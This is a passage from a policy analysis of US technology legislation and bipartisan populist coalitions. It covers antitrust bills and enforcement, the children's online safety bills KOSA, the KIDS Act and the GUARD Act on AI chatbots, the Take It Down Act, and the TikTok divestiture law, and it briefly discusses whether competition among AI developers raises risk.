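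- The second required merging companies to disclose subsidies from foreign adversaries, such as China.
- The third let state attorneys general keep their federal antitrust suits in the courts where they filed them. Previously a panel of judges could move such a suit to another state and combine it with private cases, as it did with a Texas suit against Google.

The package did not change what counts as a violation of antitrust law, and it would not have required any technology company to redesign a product. Supporters could say that companies would pay for the review of their large mergers and pay less for small ones, and that taxpayers would save $1.4 billion over five years. Every state attorney general had endorsed the third part, including Ken Paxton, a Republican from Texas, and Letitia James, a Democrat from New York. Lee and Cotton, who had voted against AICOA, urged House Republicans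 to support the whole package. The House or the Senate had already passed most of its content.

The debate was still bitter. Jordan had voted for the state-venue bill in committee, but he opposed the package because he expected the fees to give more money to the Justice Department and the FTC, which he accused of targeting conservatives. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had cosponsored the fee bill but objected to the venue rule because she thought Republican attorneys general would use it to punish platforms for moderating content.

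Buck had to persuade other Republicans. He read out praise from conservative organizations and put in the record an article about an appearance by Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, on Steve Bannon's program. Davis told Bannon that it was time for Republicans who claimed to oppose the technology companies to "put up or shut up".

The House passed a package of three antitrust bills in 2022, although most Republicans voted against it. According to Akin Gump's *House Passes Bipartisan Three-Bill Antitrust Package* (2022), 39 Republicans voted for the package and 16 Democrats voted against it. Eleven of those Democrats represented California. If all 39 Republicans had voted no, the package would have failed by 203 to 223.

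The Congressional Record shows that a left-right populist coalition supported the bill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib voted yes, as did Matt Gaetz, Andy Biggs and Paul Gosar, who switched from no during the vote. Thomas Massie, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Lauren Boebert voted no. The right-wing populists split over whether to trust the enforcers, even though the bill barely affected the companies they all attacked.

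Populists in both parties helped show that the package had a majority, but the members politically between them enacted it. Congressional leaders put the package into the year-end government funding bill, which President Biden signed on December 29, 2022, as Morrison Foerster's *Congress Increases Merger Filing Fees for Large Deals* reported. Ocasio-Cortez was the only House Democrat to vote against the bill, for reasons unrelated to antitrust, and Gaetz, Biggs and Gosar were not among the nine Republicans who voted for it.

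The spending act also raised the budgets of the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division. Jordan had been right to expect that the agencies would get more money, although Buck's allies had correctly stressed that the package itself appropriated nothing.

Congressional leaders could have added AICOA to the same spending bill, but they left out the more sweeping proposals (Mondaq, 2022). A must-pass bill can therefore get a measure passed despite a crowded calendar, but only if the leaders agree.

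### Market power and control of speech

Left-wing supporters of these bills mostly wanted to reduce the companies' economic power over workers, customers and smaller businesses. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, argued for AICOA in *Bipartisan Senate Judiciary Vote to Rein in Big Tech Monopolies*, saying that monopoly lowers wages and reduces innovation. In the debate on merger fees, the New York Democrat Mondaire Jones accused the companies of being content with "their own Gilded Age".

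The right more often complained about speech. After the Senate committee approved the app store bill, the American Principles Project accused Apple and Google of colluding against apps such as Parler, a social network popular with conservatives (*Senate Committee Votes to Advance Big Tech Antitrust Bill*, 2022). Both companies had removed Parler after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The group, which campaigns on social issues, also complained about competition and consumer choice, so the two sides differed in emphasis.

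Left-wing supporters of AICOA could read its ban on discriminatory enforcement of terms of service as protecting a small seller whom Amazon had suspended for complaining, while right-wing supporters could read it as protecting Parler. Such vague wording helps attract cosponsors, but it postpones the argument over its meaning until an agency or a judge has to interpret it.

Grassley and Klobuchar, again the lead sponsors, reintroduced the bill in June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* quotes Grassley on "censorship, favoritism or discrimination" and Klobuchar on a "monopoly problem". Hawley, Booker, Dick Durbin and Sheldon Whitehouse are cosponsors. The Teamsters union and Public Citizen endorsed the bill, as did right-wing groups such as the Bull Moose Project and Citizens for Renewing America.

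The new version covers companies with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue whose platforms reach at least 34% of Americans over the age of 12. It would not let private parties sue. The sponsors' fact sheet, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, states that the bill would give agencies no power to dictate content or the development of AI. That partly addresses the Democratic objection of 2022. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a civil liberties group, told the sponsors that the revisions had generally improved the bill.

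The bill's prospects still look poor. The committee did not take up the 2023 version, and four of the six Republicans who voted no in 2022 are still members. Within a day of the new bill's introduction, more than thirty organizations signed a letter objecting that it uses size alone to decide whom to regulate, without proof of market power. The bill will lapse when the Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first, as will the Open App Markets Act, which Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal reintroduced in June 2025.

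### Populists in charge of enforcement

The coalition also had a route that required no new legislation, because a president can pursue antitrust cases under existing statutes, the main ones dating from 1890 and 1914. In June 2021 the Senate voted 69 to 28 to confirm Lina Khan, who had worked on Cicilline's investigation, to the FTC. As chair, she aggressively challenged large mergers and technology companies. A few Republicans, including Gaetz and the future vice president JD Vance, praised her so warmly that reporters called them "Khanservatives".

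They were a minority in their party. In the 2022 debate the California Republican Tom McClintock called her "a radical leftist", and Mike Johnson, who became Speaker the next year, described some of her actions as "just outrageous". Gaetz and Vance also risked little by admiring her, since they could do so without voting for her budget.

Donald Trump replaced Khan in January 2025, but he chose Gail Slater, who had advised Vance in the Senate, to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division. In her first major speech she defended vigorous enforcement as a conservative tradition that protects consumers, workers and smaller businesses from "Goliaths", according to the law firm Proskauer. Her aims were close to what the left wanted from antitrust, though she described them differently.

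Slater led the antitrust division for less than a year. The division had sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying its rival Juniper Networks for $14 billion, arguing that two companies would control 70% of a market for networking equipment, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The department then settled. FGS Global's *Power Struggle at DOJ* (2026) recounts that the department fired two of her senior lawyers in July 2025 after they opposed the settlement, and that one of them, Roger Alford, accused it of favoring friends of the president's movement. The department later let the two largest real estate brokerages merge without the longer review that Slater reportedly wanted.

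The last dispute was over settlement talks with the ticket company Live Nation. Slater left on February 12, 2026. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) described a conflict between her "more populist bent" and superiors who preferred deals, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Chief's Exit Shakes Up Private Litigants, States* (2026) reported that the White House had asked her to resign. Senator Elizabeth Warren defended her, saying in a statement from her office, *Warren Statement on Trump DOJ Ousting Top Antitrust Official* (2026), that the dismissal "looks like corruption".

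Relying on enforcement meant the coalition didn't have to write a bill, but it made Slater's policy depend on one president's willingness to tolerate it. Warren could help confirm Slater but had no power to keep her in office. An AI law that lets political appointees decide which models companies may release would have the same weakness.

### The Google and Meta cases in late 2026

The antitrust cases have continued through several changes of leadership. The first Trump administration sued Google over its search engine and Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Biden administration sued Google again over its advertising technology. Courts found that Google had illegal monopolies in both of its cases. The government lost the Meta case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the company did not hold a monopoly, and the FTC appealed in January 2026.

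The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have not won a breakup in any of their cases against the large technology companies. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* put their record at "0-3", with trials of Amazon and Apple still ahead. In the advertising case, the judge ordered Google to open up its technology but refused to split the business. Google is appealing, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the department might appeal as well.

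Both sides have appealed in the search case. The government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

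Both sides in Congress cite the record of the Google cases. Opponents of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act argue that the cases prove existing law is adequate. Its supporters can point out that the search case is in its seventh year and that Google still pays to be the default search engine. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, concludes that judges and legislators will make mistakes if they rely on an outdated view of a fast-changing market.

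### Would more competition make AI more dangerous?

These measures are distributional rules, and none requires model testing. Some people who worry about frontier AI think competition makes developers careless, so the measures could still affect safety indirectly.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) formalized that argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a given level of ability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, and more care slows it down. The team with the highest ability minus care wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability one minus the team's care.

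If the teams know each other's abilities and each considers losing as bad as a disaster, the leader can take only as much care as its lead over the runner-up. If it took more, a careless runner-up could overtake it. With abilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, so the chance of disaster rises from about 67% to 83%. A team with no rivals would take full care.

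The mechanism is plausible, though the numbers mean little in themselves. It depends on there being a winner-take-all prize and no outside rule. If the law required the same tests of every developer, an extra competitor would do much less harm.

AICOA also probably would not add many teams to the race. It regulates how the largest platforms treat businesses that depend on them, so it might help a smaller company's chatbot compete with Google's on Android phones, but it would not fund the computing power needed to train a frontier model. The race may also be crowded already. CCIA, making a different argument, says that most of the $412 billion in venture capital invested in the United States in the first half of 2026 went to AI companies founded since 2015.

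Supporters of antitrust reply that concentration is itself a danger, because a monopolist has less reason to fear losing customers over an unsafe product and can use its profits to defeat regulation. The campaign against AICOA is a fair example of the second problem. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expect the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly. They recommend that antitrust authorities keep the market open to challengers and that regulators set standards for safety and reliability, because competition may be too weak to ensure either.

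One argument against antitrust action is that a small number of developers would be easier for a government to inspect. But that advantage exists only if the government is willing to inspect them, and very large companies are better able to persuade it not to. Some opponents of monopoly also suspect that the companies' warnings about AI are meant to keep rivals out.

The sharpest conflict is over agreements among developers. An agreement among the three leading companies to delay their next models until they had finished certain tests might be the quickest way to end a race, but antitrust law prohibits many agreements among competitors to limit output. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but a populist of either party would have to trust the largest AI companies to meet in private and decide when to release their products.

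## Children's online safety, from social media to chatbots

Bills to protect children online have attracted far more votes in Congress than the antitrust bills did, but only a narrow one has become law. The best known is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2022. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), Blackburn traced the bill to a series of hearings on social media platforms. The bill is a user-protection rule whose central provision is a duty of care.

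### How the duty of care would work

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, for example. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) describes a four-part duty of care in the version of the bill that a Senate committee approved in August 2026.

1. It applies to covered platforms, which include social media as well as video games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors are reasonably likely to use.
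2. It concerns design features, such as autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. It does not make the platform answer for each post.
3. The platform must take reasonable care, when it creates and runs those features, to prevent and reduce a list of harms to minors. The list includes eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and diagnosable depression and anxiety connected with compulsive use. It also covers sexual exploitation, severe threats of violence, drug sales, gambling and financial deception.
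4. If the FTC believes that a platform has fallen short, it can sue, and a court decides what a reasonable company would have done.

Suppose a 14-year-old lingers on dieting videos, and a video app responds by filling her feed with more extreme ones. If she develops an eating disorder, that alone would not make the company liable. The FTC would have to show that the company was careless in designing its recommendations, perhaps because it ignored its own research or rejected a cheap fix. Under such a rule, Congress need not foresee every harmful feature, but companies cannot be sure beforehand how much care is enough.

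### The Senate vote of 2024 and the House

In July 2024 the Senate took up KOSA together with an update of the 1998 children's privacy law. It voted 86 to 1 to end debate, with Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed. The Senate Press Gallery (2024) listed Bernie Sanders and JD Vance among the absentees. Five days later the Senate passed the package 91 to 3. Axios (2024) called it the most substantial technology regulation to get through the Senate in years.

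Paul, Mike Lee of Utah and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, voted no. Wyden feared that a future administration could use the bill to press companies to censor information about gay and transgender people and reproductive health, according to The Hill's *These 3 senators voted against children online safety bills*. He also thought it could expose services to lawsuits for offering encryption. Paul said that "government mandates and censorship" would not protect children and that parents should guide them, according to The Daily Wire. Lee complained that the Senate had blocked his proposal, the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography sites to check users' ages.

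These three formed a kind of left-right coalition, but it was civil-libertarian rather than populist. The vote is also poor evidence of what populists can achieve, since nearly all senators between the left and right ends of the chamber voted yes.

The House never voted on the package. Its Energy and Commerce Committee approved a weakened version in September 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson did not schedule a floor vote. He said he supported its aim but worried that an overly broad text would restrict free speech. In December the sponsors negotiated a rewrite with Elon Musk's company X to meet Republican objections, but Johnson still declined to hold a vote before the Congress ended. Supporters blamed lobbying by tech companies. Johnson's stated concern and the lobbying both weighed against a vote, so it is hard to know how much each mattered.

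### Two versions in 2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in May 2025 with the support of both Senate party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* noted a new clause meant to stop the government from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of users' protected speech. By June 2026 the bill had 76 cosponsors, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Their votes and Blackburn's would be enough to end debate in the Senate and even to override a veto there. But the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, did not vote on the bill until August 5, when it approved it unanimously, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

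The House had meanwhile written its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care. In March 2026, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a text on a party-line vote that would have preempted state laws on similar subjects. In May, 45 state attorneys general from both parties objected. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then agreed on a text that overrides state laws only where they conflict with it and lets states protect minors more strictly.

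| | Senate KOSA, August 2026 | KOSA section of the House KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in designing features | Reasonable policies and procedures |
| Eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety | On the list of harms | Not on the list |
| Games, messaging and streaming | Included if minors are likely to use them | Some probably fall outside |
| Deadline for answering a report of harm | 10 days, or 21 for smaller platforms | 10 days |

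A company could satisfy much of the House bill by adopting sensible policies and enforcing them. The Senate bill goes further because a court could examine whether the product itself was carelessly made. But the House bill also requires a setting to limit features that encourage compulsive use, so the two are closer in practice than one would expect from the argument between their sponsors.

The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill cleared that threshold by eleven votes. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026) shows that Republicans voted 162 to 32 in favor and Democrats more narrowly, 104 to 85.

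Two populists opposed the kids' safety package for different reasons. Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026) reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez voted no partly because of the warning from the attorneys general, although they had sent it before Guthrie and Pallone softened the preemption. Thomas Massie called the package a "dangerous" threat to privacy. Stronger protection for state laws might have won over Ocasio-Cortez, but it would not have addressed Massie's objection.

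Some opponents also feared that the bill would weaken lawsuits against the companies. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that platforms could use it to get cases like those they had lost in New Mexico and California thrown out. The bill's text offers limited support for her argument. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) notes that the bill expressly preserves state tort and product liability law. But a company could still tell a jury that it had met the federal standard, which might help its defense.

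Blackburn was also working with the White House on a package that would combine KOSA with age checks, a property right in one's own voice and likeness, and preemption of some state AI laws. Blumenthal, her KOSA cosponsor, warned against an alliance between the White House and the technology companies. Many of KOSA's 76 cosponsors would not endorse that combination. If neither version becomes law before the Congress ends in January 2027, both will lapse.

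### Why the Take It Down Act became law

The Take It Down Act passed the same Congress in only a few months. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

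The Take It Down Act was much narrower than the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The victim identifies an intimate image published without consent, and the platform deletes it. No one has to decide whether a recommendation system contributed to a teenager's depression, and the platform can keep the features that earn its advertising revenue. Most states already had laws against publishing such images, so few legislators wanted to defend the practice.

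Opposition was weak. Meta, Google and other large companies supported the bill. Civil-liberties groups warned that people would send false takedown requests to silence lawful speech and that platforms would delete posts before checking the requests, but they persuaded almost no one in Congress. Massie was one of the two members who voted no. Melania Trump also campaigned for the act, and her husband promoted it in an address to Congress, which gave Republican leaders a reason to make time for it.

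One success and one failure are too few to separate these causes. Scope probably mattered most, because it helps to explain the other two. Companies could support a removal rule, and the president could support it without confronting them. A broader bill on AI likenesses, which would require platforms to remove fakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, has moved more slowly. It was still at the committee stage when Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) described it in June.

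### Parents and family groups turn to AI

Lawsuits brought chatbots into the debate. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT before his death. Both families testified the next month before a Senate subcommittee that Josh Hawley chairs. Hawley told Axios that talking to such parents and reading the chats had convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act.

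Other families have since joined them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes the case of Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The companies have disputed that their products caused such deaths. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the suits in January 2026, so no jury decided the question of cause in those cases. The chat records have nonetheless given legislators a detailed account of the messages a product sent to a particular child, which is rare in technology policy.

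Religious and family groups give Republicans a conservative reason to regulate. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, described a "pro-family" wing of the right that includes people at the Institute for Family Studies, a research group, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Michael Toscano of the institute wanted the White House to set up a working group on technology and the family and to consult religious Americans about AI. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage saw the dispute as one about human nature, and argued that people who regard humans as soul and body will have a different idea of a good life from people who think humans are material and programmable.

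Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes internet tools for children, told Mitchell that this wing had allied itself with populists and with people who worry about China. He said the three groups together make up more than 80% of Trump's base. That looks like a guess, and Estes has a commercial interest. But these groups closely resemble the Baptists in Bruce Yandle's theory, and they can defend regulation to Republican voters in terms that a Democratic cosponsor can't use.

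They do not always support the compromise on offer. In June 2026 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which began in the 1960s as a clergy campaign against pornography, held a briefing at which a law professor attacked the KIDS Act as a shield for social media companies. Other conservatives opposed the bill because they thought it went too far. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA to Congress* (2026) objected to its sweeping mandates and new federal programs.

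### What the GUARD Act would do

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after the parents' hearing. Its main provision bans AI companions for anyone under 18. The committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship with the user. The chatbot must also show affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. Character.AI's products plainly fit this definition. A general assistant that talks to a lonely teenager every night might fit too, so the ban could reach the developers of frontier models.

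To enforce the ban, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect and restore each one only after checking that the user was an adult. It could check age with a government identity document, a bank record, a verified app-store account or another commercially reasonable method, but typing a birth date would not be enough. The ban has no exception for parental consent.

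The bill would require all consumer chatbots, not just companions, to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human. It would also bar them from claiming to be licensed therapists or doctors. Finally, it would create two crimes, which apply when a company knows or recklessly disregards that its chatbot does one of the following.

- The chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct.
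- The chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence.

The maximum fine is $250,000 per offense, up from $100,000 in the original bill. Civil penalties for breaking the age-check and companion rules have the same limit, and each violation counts separately. If a court counted each of 100,000 minors with companion accounts as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum would be $25 billion.

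The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026. The vote was 22 to 0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched from the audience, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on May 11, making it eligible for a floor vote.

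Thirteen Democrats and six Republicans had joined Hawley as cosponsors by May. The Republicans include Blackburn, Tom Cotton and Lee. Lee had voted against KOSA, but his support for this bill is consistent with his call for age checks in 2024. The bill shows that a right-wing populist can lead a successful committee effort, but it is not yet a left-right populist measure because Sanders and Elizabeth Warren are not cosponsors.

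It also competes with other proposals. The House has already passed the chatbot rules in the KIDS Act, which would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is not a person, give them crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a separate framework built on safety, privacy and parental control, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved four child-safety bills that also dealt with chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Senators who all want to protect children from chatbots could easily run out of time while choosing among these proposals.

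### Age checks, speech and the sponsors' replies

The simplest objection from civil-liberties groups is that a site can't treat minors differently without checking every user's age. KOSA and the KOSA section of the House bill both state that they do not require age verification. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) that companies will verify ages anyway. If a court can hold a platform responsible for users it "should have known" were minors, the safe course is to collect identity documents or scan faces. The Congressional Research Service also expects that some platforms would check ages, while others might change their service for all users.

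The GUARD Act explicitly requires age checks for companion chatbots. EFF objects that adults who cannot prove their age would lose access, and that small developers would struggle with the cost while the largest companies gained power. The committee partly addressed such complaints by limiting the requirement to companions, since the original bill covered every chatbot. Companies must also collect as little data as they can, encrypt it when they transmit it and never sell it. These limits would reduce the damage from a leak, but people would still have to show identification before using companion chatbots.

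The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. The Supreme Court applied a fairly lenient test when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, but some lower courts have applied a much stricter test to other limits on minors' access to online platforms. Most conversations with a companion chatbot are not pornographic, so the Texas decision doesn't guarantee that the GUARD Act would survive.

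The second dispute is about who decides what children may read. On the left, many LGBTQ groups shared Wyden's fear of censorship. That fear grew in 2023 when Blackburn, in a video for a Christian family-policy group, talked about protecting children from transgender influence shortly before she mentioned KOSA. Her office replied that the bill would not target any community. Critics on the right, and free-speech groups that belong to neither side, fear government control in general. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that the House bill would let officials "reshape the internet as we know it."

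KOSA's sponsors answer that the duty concerns design, not content. In 2024 they also agreed to leave enforcement of the duty to the FTC, so that state attorneys general could not use it against material they disliked, and several large LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition. The 2025 clause on protected speech addresses the same fear of censorship on both the left and the right.

These changes do more to restrain officials than to restrain companies. Autoplay can be harmful whatever it plays, but a recommendation system promotes an eating disorder only if it recommends certain videos, so a court would have to look at content to judge the design. The easiest way for a platform to protect itself might be to hide the whole subject from minors, including videos that help people recover. Blumenthal answers that the alternative has already failed. In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting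 Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, published by his Senate office, he applied the experience of social media to AI companies and declared, "I'm done with 'trust us'". That is a good reason to pass some rule, but it doesn't answer the objection that this one would require courts to judge content.

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, draws the opposite lesson from social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls to bans and age checks. Ambrose also fears a patchwork of rules, with nearly 100 chatbot bills before state legislatures. Hawley, by contrast, counts child safety among his reasons for opposing preemption.

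### What could carry over to frontier AI

Congress could extend a duty of care to the developers of frontier AI without predicting which capability will prove dangerous. But courts would find it harder to decide what counts as "reasonable" care for these developers than for social media platforms, which they can compare with one another and judge against two decades of research. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they chose most of their safety practices themselves. A court can find a whole industry careless, but it would have little besides those practices to measure a developer against unless Congress or an agency first set standards for testing.

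The audit rules would need more changes to suit frontier AI. The KIDS Act would require an independent audit within 18 months and every year after that. The platform would have to send the results to the FTC within 30 days and publish some of them within 45. These audits check whether parental tools exist and how the platform handles complaints. An auditor of a frontier model would have to find out what the model can do, preferably before release. A yearly audit would also miss any model that a company trains and replaces between audits.

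Liability is the least promising of these tools for the worst cases. It works when victims can prove what happened and the company can pay, as in the chatbot suits. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the size of the harm warrants. Liability could still help with smaller accidents, which may warn of larger ones.

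The politics of child safety would be harder to transfer to frontier AI. Garcia and the Raines could tell senators what had happened to their sons, whereas people who warn of catastrophic risk have to rely on forecasts and laboratory tests. A company can also give up offering companions to minors. Character.AI announced the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. A frontier developer could not withdraw its most capable models without giving up most of its business, so it would fight restrictions on them much harder. Even with bereaved parents in the audience and 91 votes in the Senate, KOSA has not become law.

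The committee also limited the GUARD Act so it would not become a general AI law. The original bill's criminal provisions covered anyone who designed or developed an offending chatbot, but the amended ones cover only those who make it publicly available. The attorney general could write rules to carry out the act, but could not regulate how companies develop or deploy AI outside its scope. A company that built a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would have no obligations under the act.

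## The TikTok law

The law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose the app's place in American app stores went from introduction to signature in 50 days in 2024. The Kids Online Safety Act, by contrast, has been before Congress in one version or another since February 2022. Congress has enacted nothing harsher than the TikTok law against a large social media company in recent years. The House majority that passed it was worried about China rather than united by anger at technology companies, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Greg Casar, Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene all voted against it.

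### A sale or a ban

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act penalizes American companies that keep TikTok available, not TikTok's users. After the deadline, app stores could not offer or update TikTok, and hosting companies could not keep it running. The bill text printed in the Congressional Record's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) set the penalty at up to $5,000 for each American user who had access as a result of a violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

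ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the president had to determine two things about the sale:

- It would end a foreign adversary's control of the app. The bill counted a company as under such control if owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea held at least 20% of it.
- It would rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos and agreements to share data.

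The deadline was January 19, 2025, 270 days after enactment. The president could extend it once, by at most 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. He could also apply the law to other apps with more than a million monthly users if a company from one of the four countries controlled them and he found that they posed a significant threat to national security.

### How it passed in 50 days

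Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill on March 5, 2024. Two days later the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0, as Ripon Advance reported. That morning TikTok had sent its users a pop-up message urging them to call Congress, and many of the callers were children. Supporters of the bill cited the campaign as a demonstration of what China could do with the app. The House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 to 65.

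The bill then went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Maria Cantwell, wanted to give ByteDance longer to find a buyer. House leaders extended the deadline from 180 days to 270 and put the text into a broader national-security bill, which the House passed 360 to 58 on April 20, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 8038* (2024). House leaders combined that bill with aid to Israel, Ukraine and the Indo-Pacific and sent the package to the Senate. On April 23 the Senate voted 80 to 19 to end debate and 79 to 18 to pass the package, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, April 23, 2024* (2024). President Biden signed it the next day.

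The Senate voted on the TikTok law only as part of a 2024 foreign aid package, so the roll call is a poor guide to who wanted the law. Josh Hawley had campaigned against the app for years. He wrote the ban on installing it on government devices, which Congress enacted in the December 2022 spending bill, and in 2023 he tried to pass a nationwide ban by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected. Hawley nonetheless voted against the 2024 package, which included aid to Ukraine that he opposed. Bernie Sanders also voted no, because of the military aid to Israel.

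### The 65 opponents in the House

The House vote in March is much more informative, because members voted on the TikTok bill by itself. Republicans supported it by 197 to 15 and Democrats by 155 to 50, with one Democrat voting "present", according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, March 13th, 2024* (2024). About a quarter of the Democrats who took part voted no, compared with 7% of the Republicans.

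Nearly all the left-wing populists opposed the TikTok bill. Of the six Squad members who had voted against the infrastructure bill in 2021, five voted no and the sixth, Rashida Tlaib, did not vote. Casar, Ro Khanna and Pramila Jayapal, who then chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also voted no. But other members of that caucus, such as Jamie Raskin and Maxine Waters, voted yes. The Democratic opponents also included members not usually considered populists, among them Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee.

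Most populists on the right supported the bill, but Massie, Greene, Matt Gaetz and Andy Biggs voted no. Most of the 15 Republican opponents were current or former members of the Freedom Caucus, but its chair, Bob Good, voted yes, and so did Jim Jordan, one of its founders. Chip Roy of Texas, another member, cosponsored the bill and spoke for it. Lauren Boebert switched from no to yes during the vote.

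The vote was thus only partly an ends-against-the-middle vote. Most of the left end opposed the bill, but only a small part of the right end did. The House used a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, so 140 opponents could have blocked the bill, but there were fewer than half that many.

Massie controlled the opposition's time in the debate and gave some of it to two California Democrats, Robert Garcia and Sydney Kamlager-Dove. Their arguments were surprisingly similar.

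| Objection | Republican speakers | Democratic speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Americans have a right to receive information, even foreign propaganda (Massie, Dan Bishop) | A ban would silence users and hurt people who earn a living on the app (Garcia, Kamlager-Dove) |
| Presidential power | A president could stretch the law to cover other apps (Massie) | The bill gives a future president a "blank check" (Kamlager-Dove) |
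| Security agencies | Federal agencies had already pressed American platforms to suppress speech (Bishop, Greene) | Neither speaker raised this |
| No general privacy law | Companies could still sell Americans' data through brokers (David Schweikert) | China could still buy or steal the data, and the rules should be the same for every platform (Kamlager-Dove, Garcia) |

Only distrust of the security agencies was unique to the right. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, thought the bill's real purpose was to make platforms cooperate with "three-letter agencies" in moderating content. Bishop pointed out that the Justice Department had helped draft the bill while the Supreme Court was considering whether federal officials had unlawfully pressured social media companies to remove posts.

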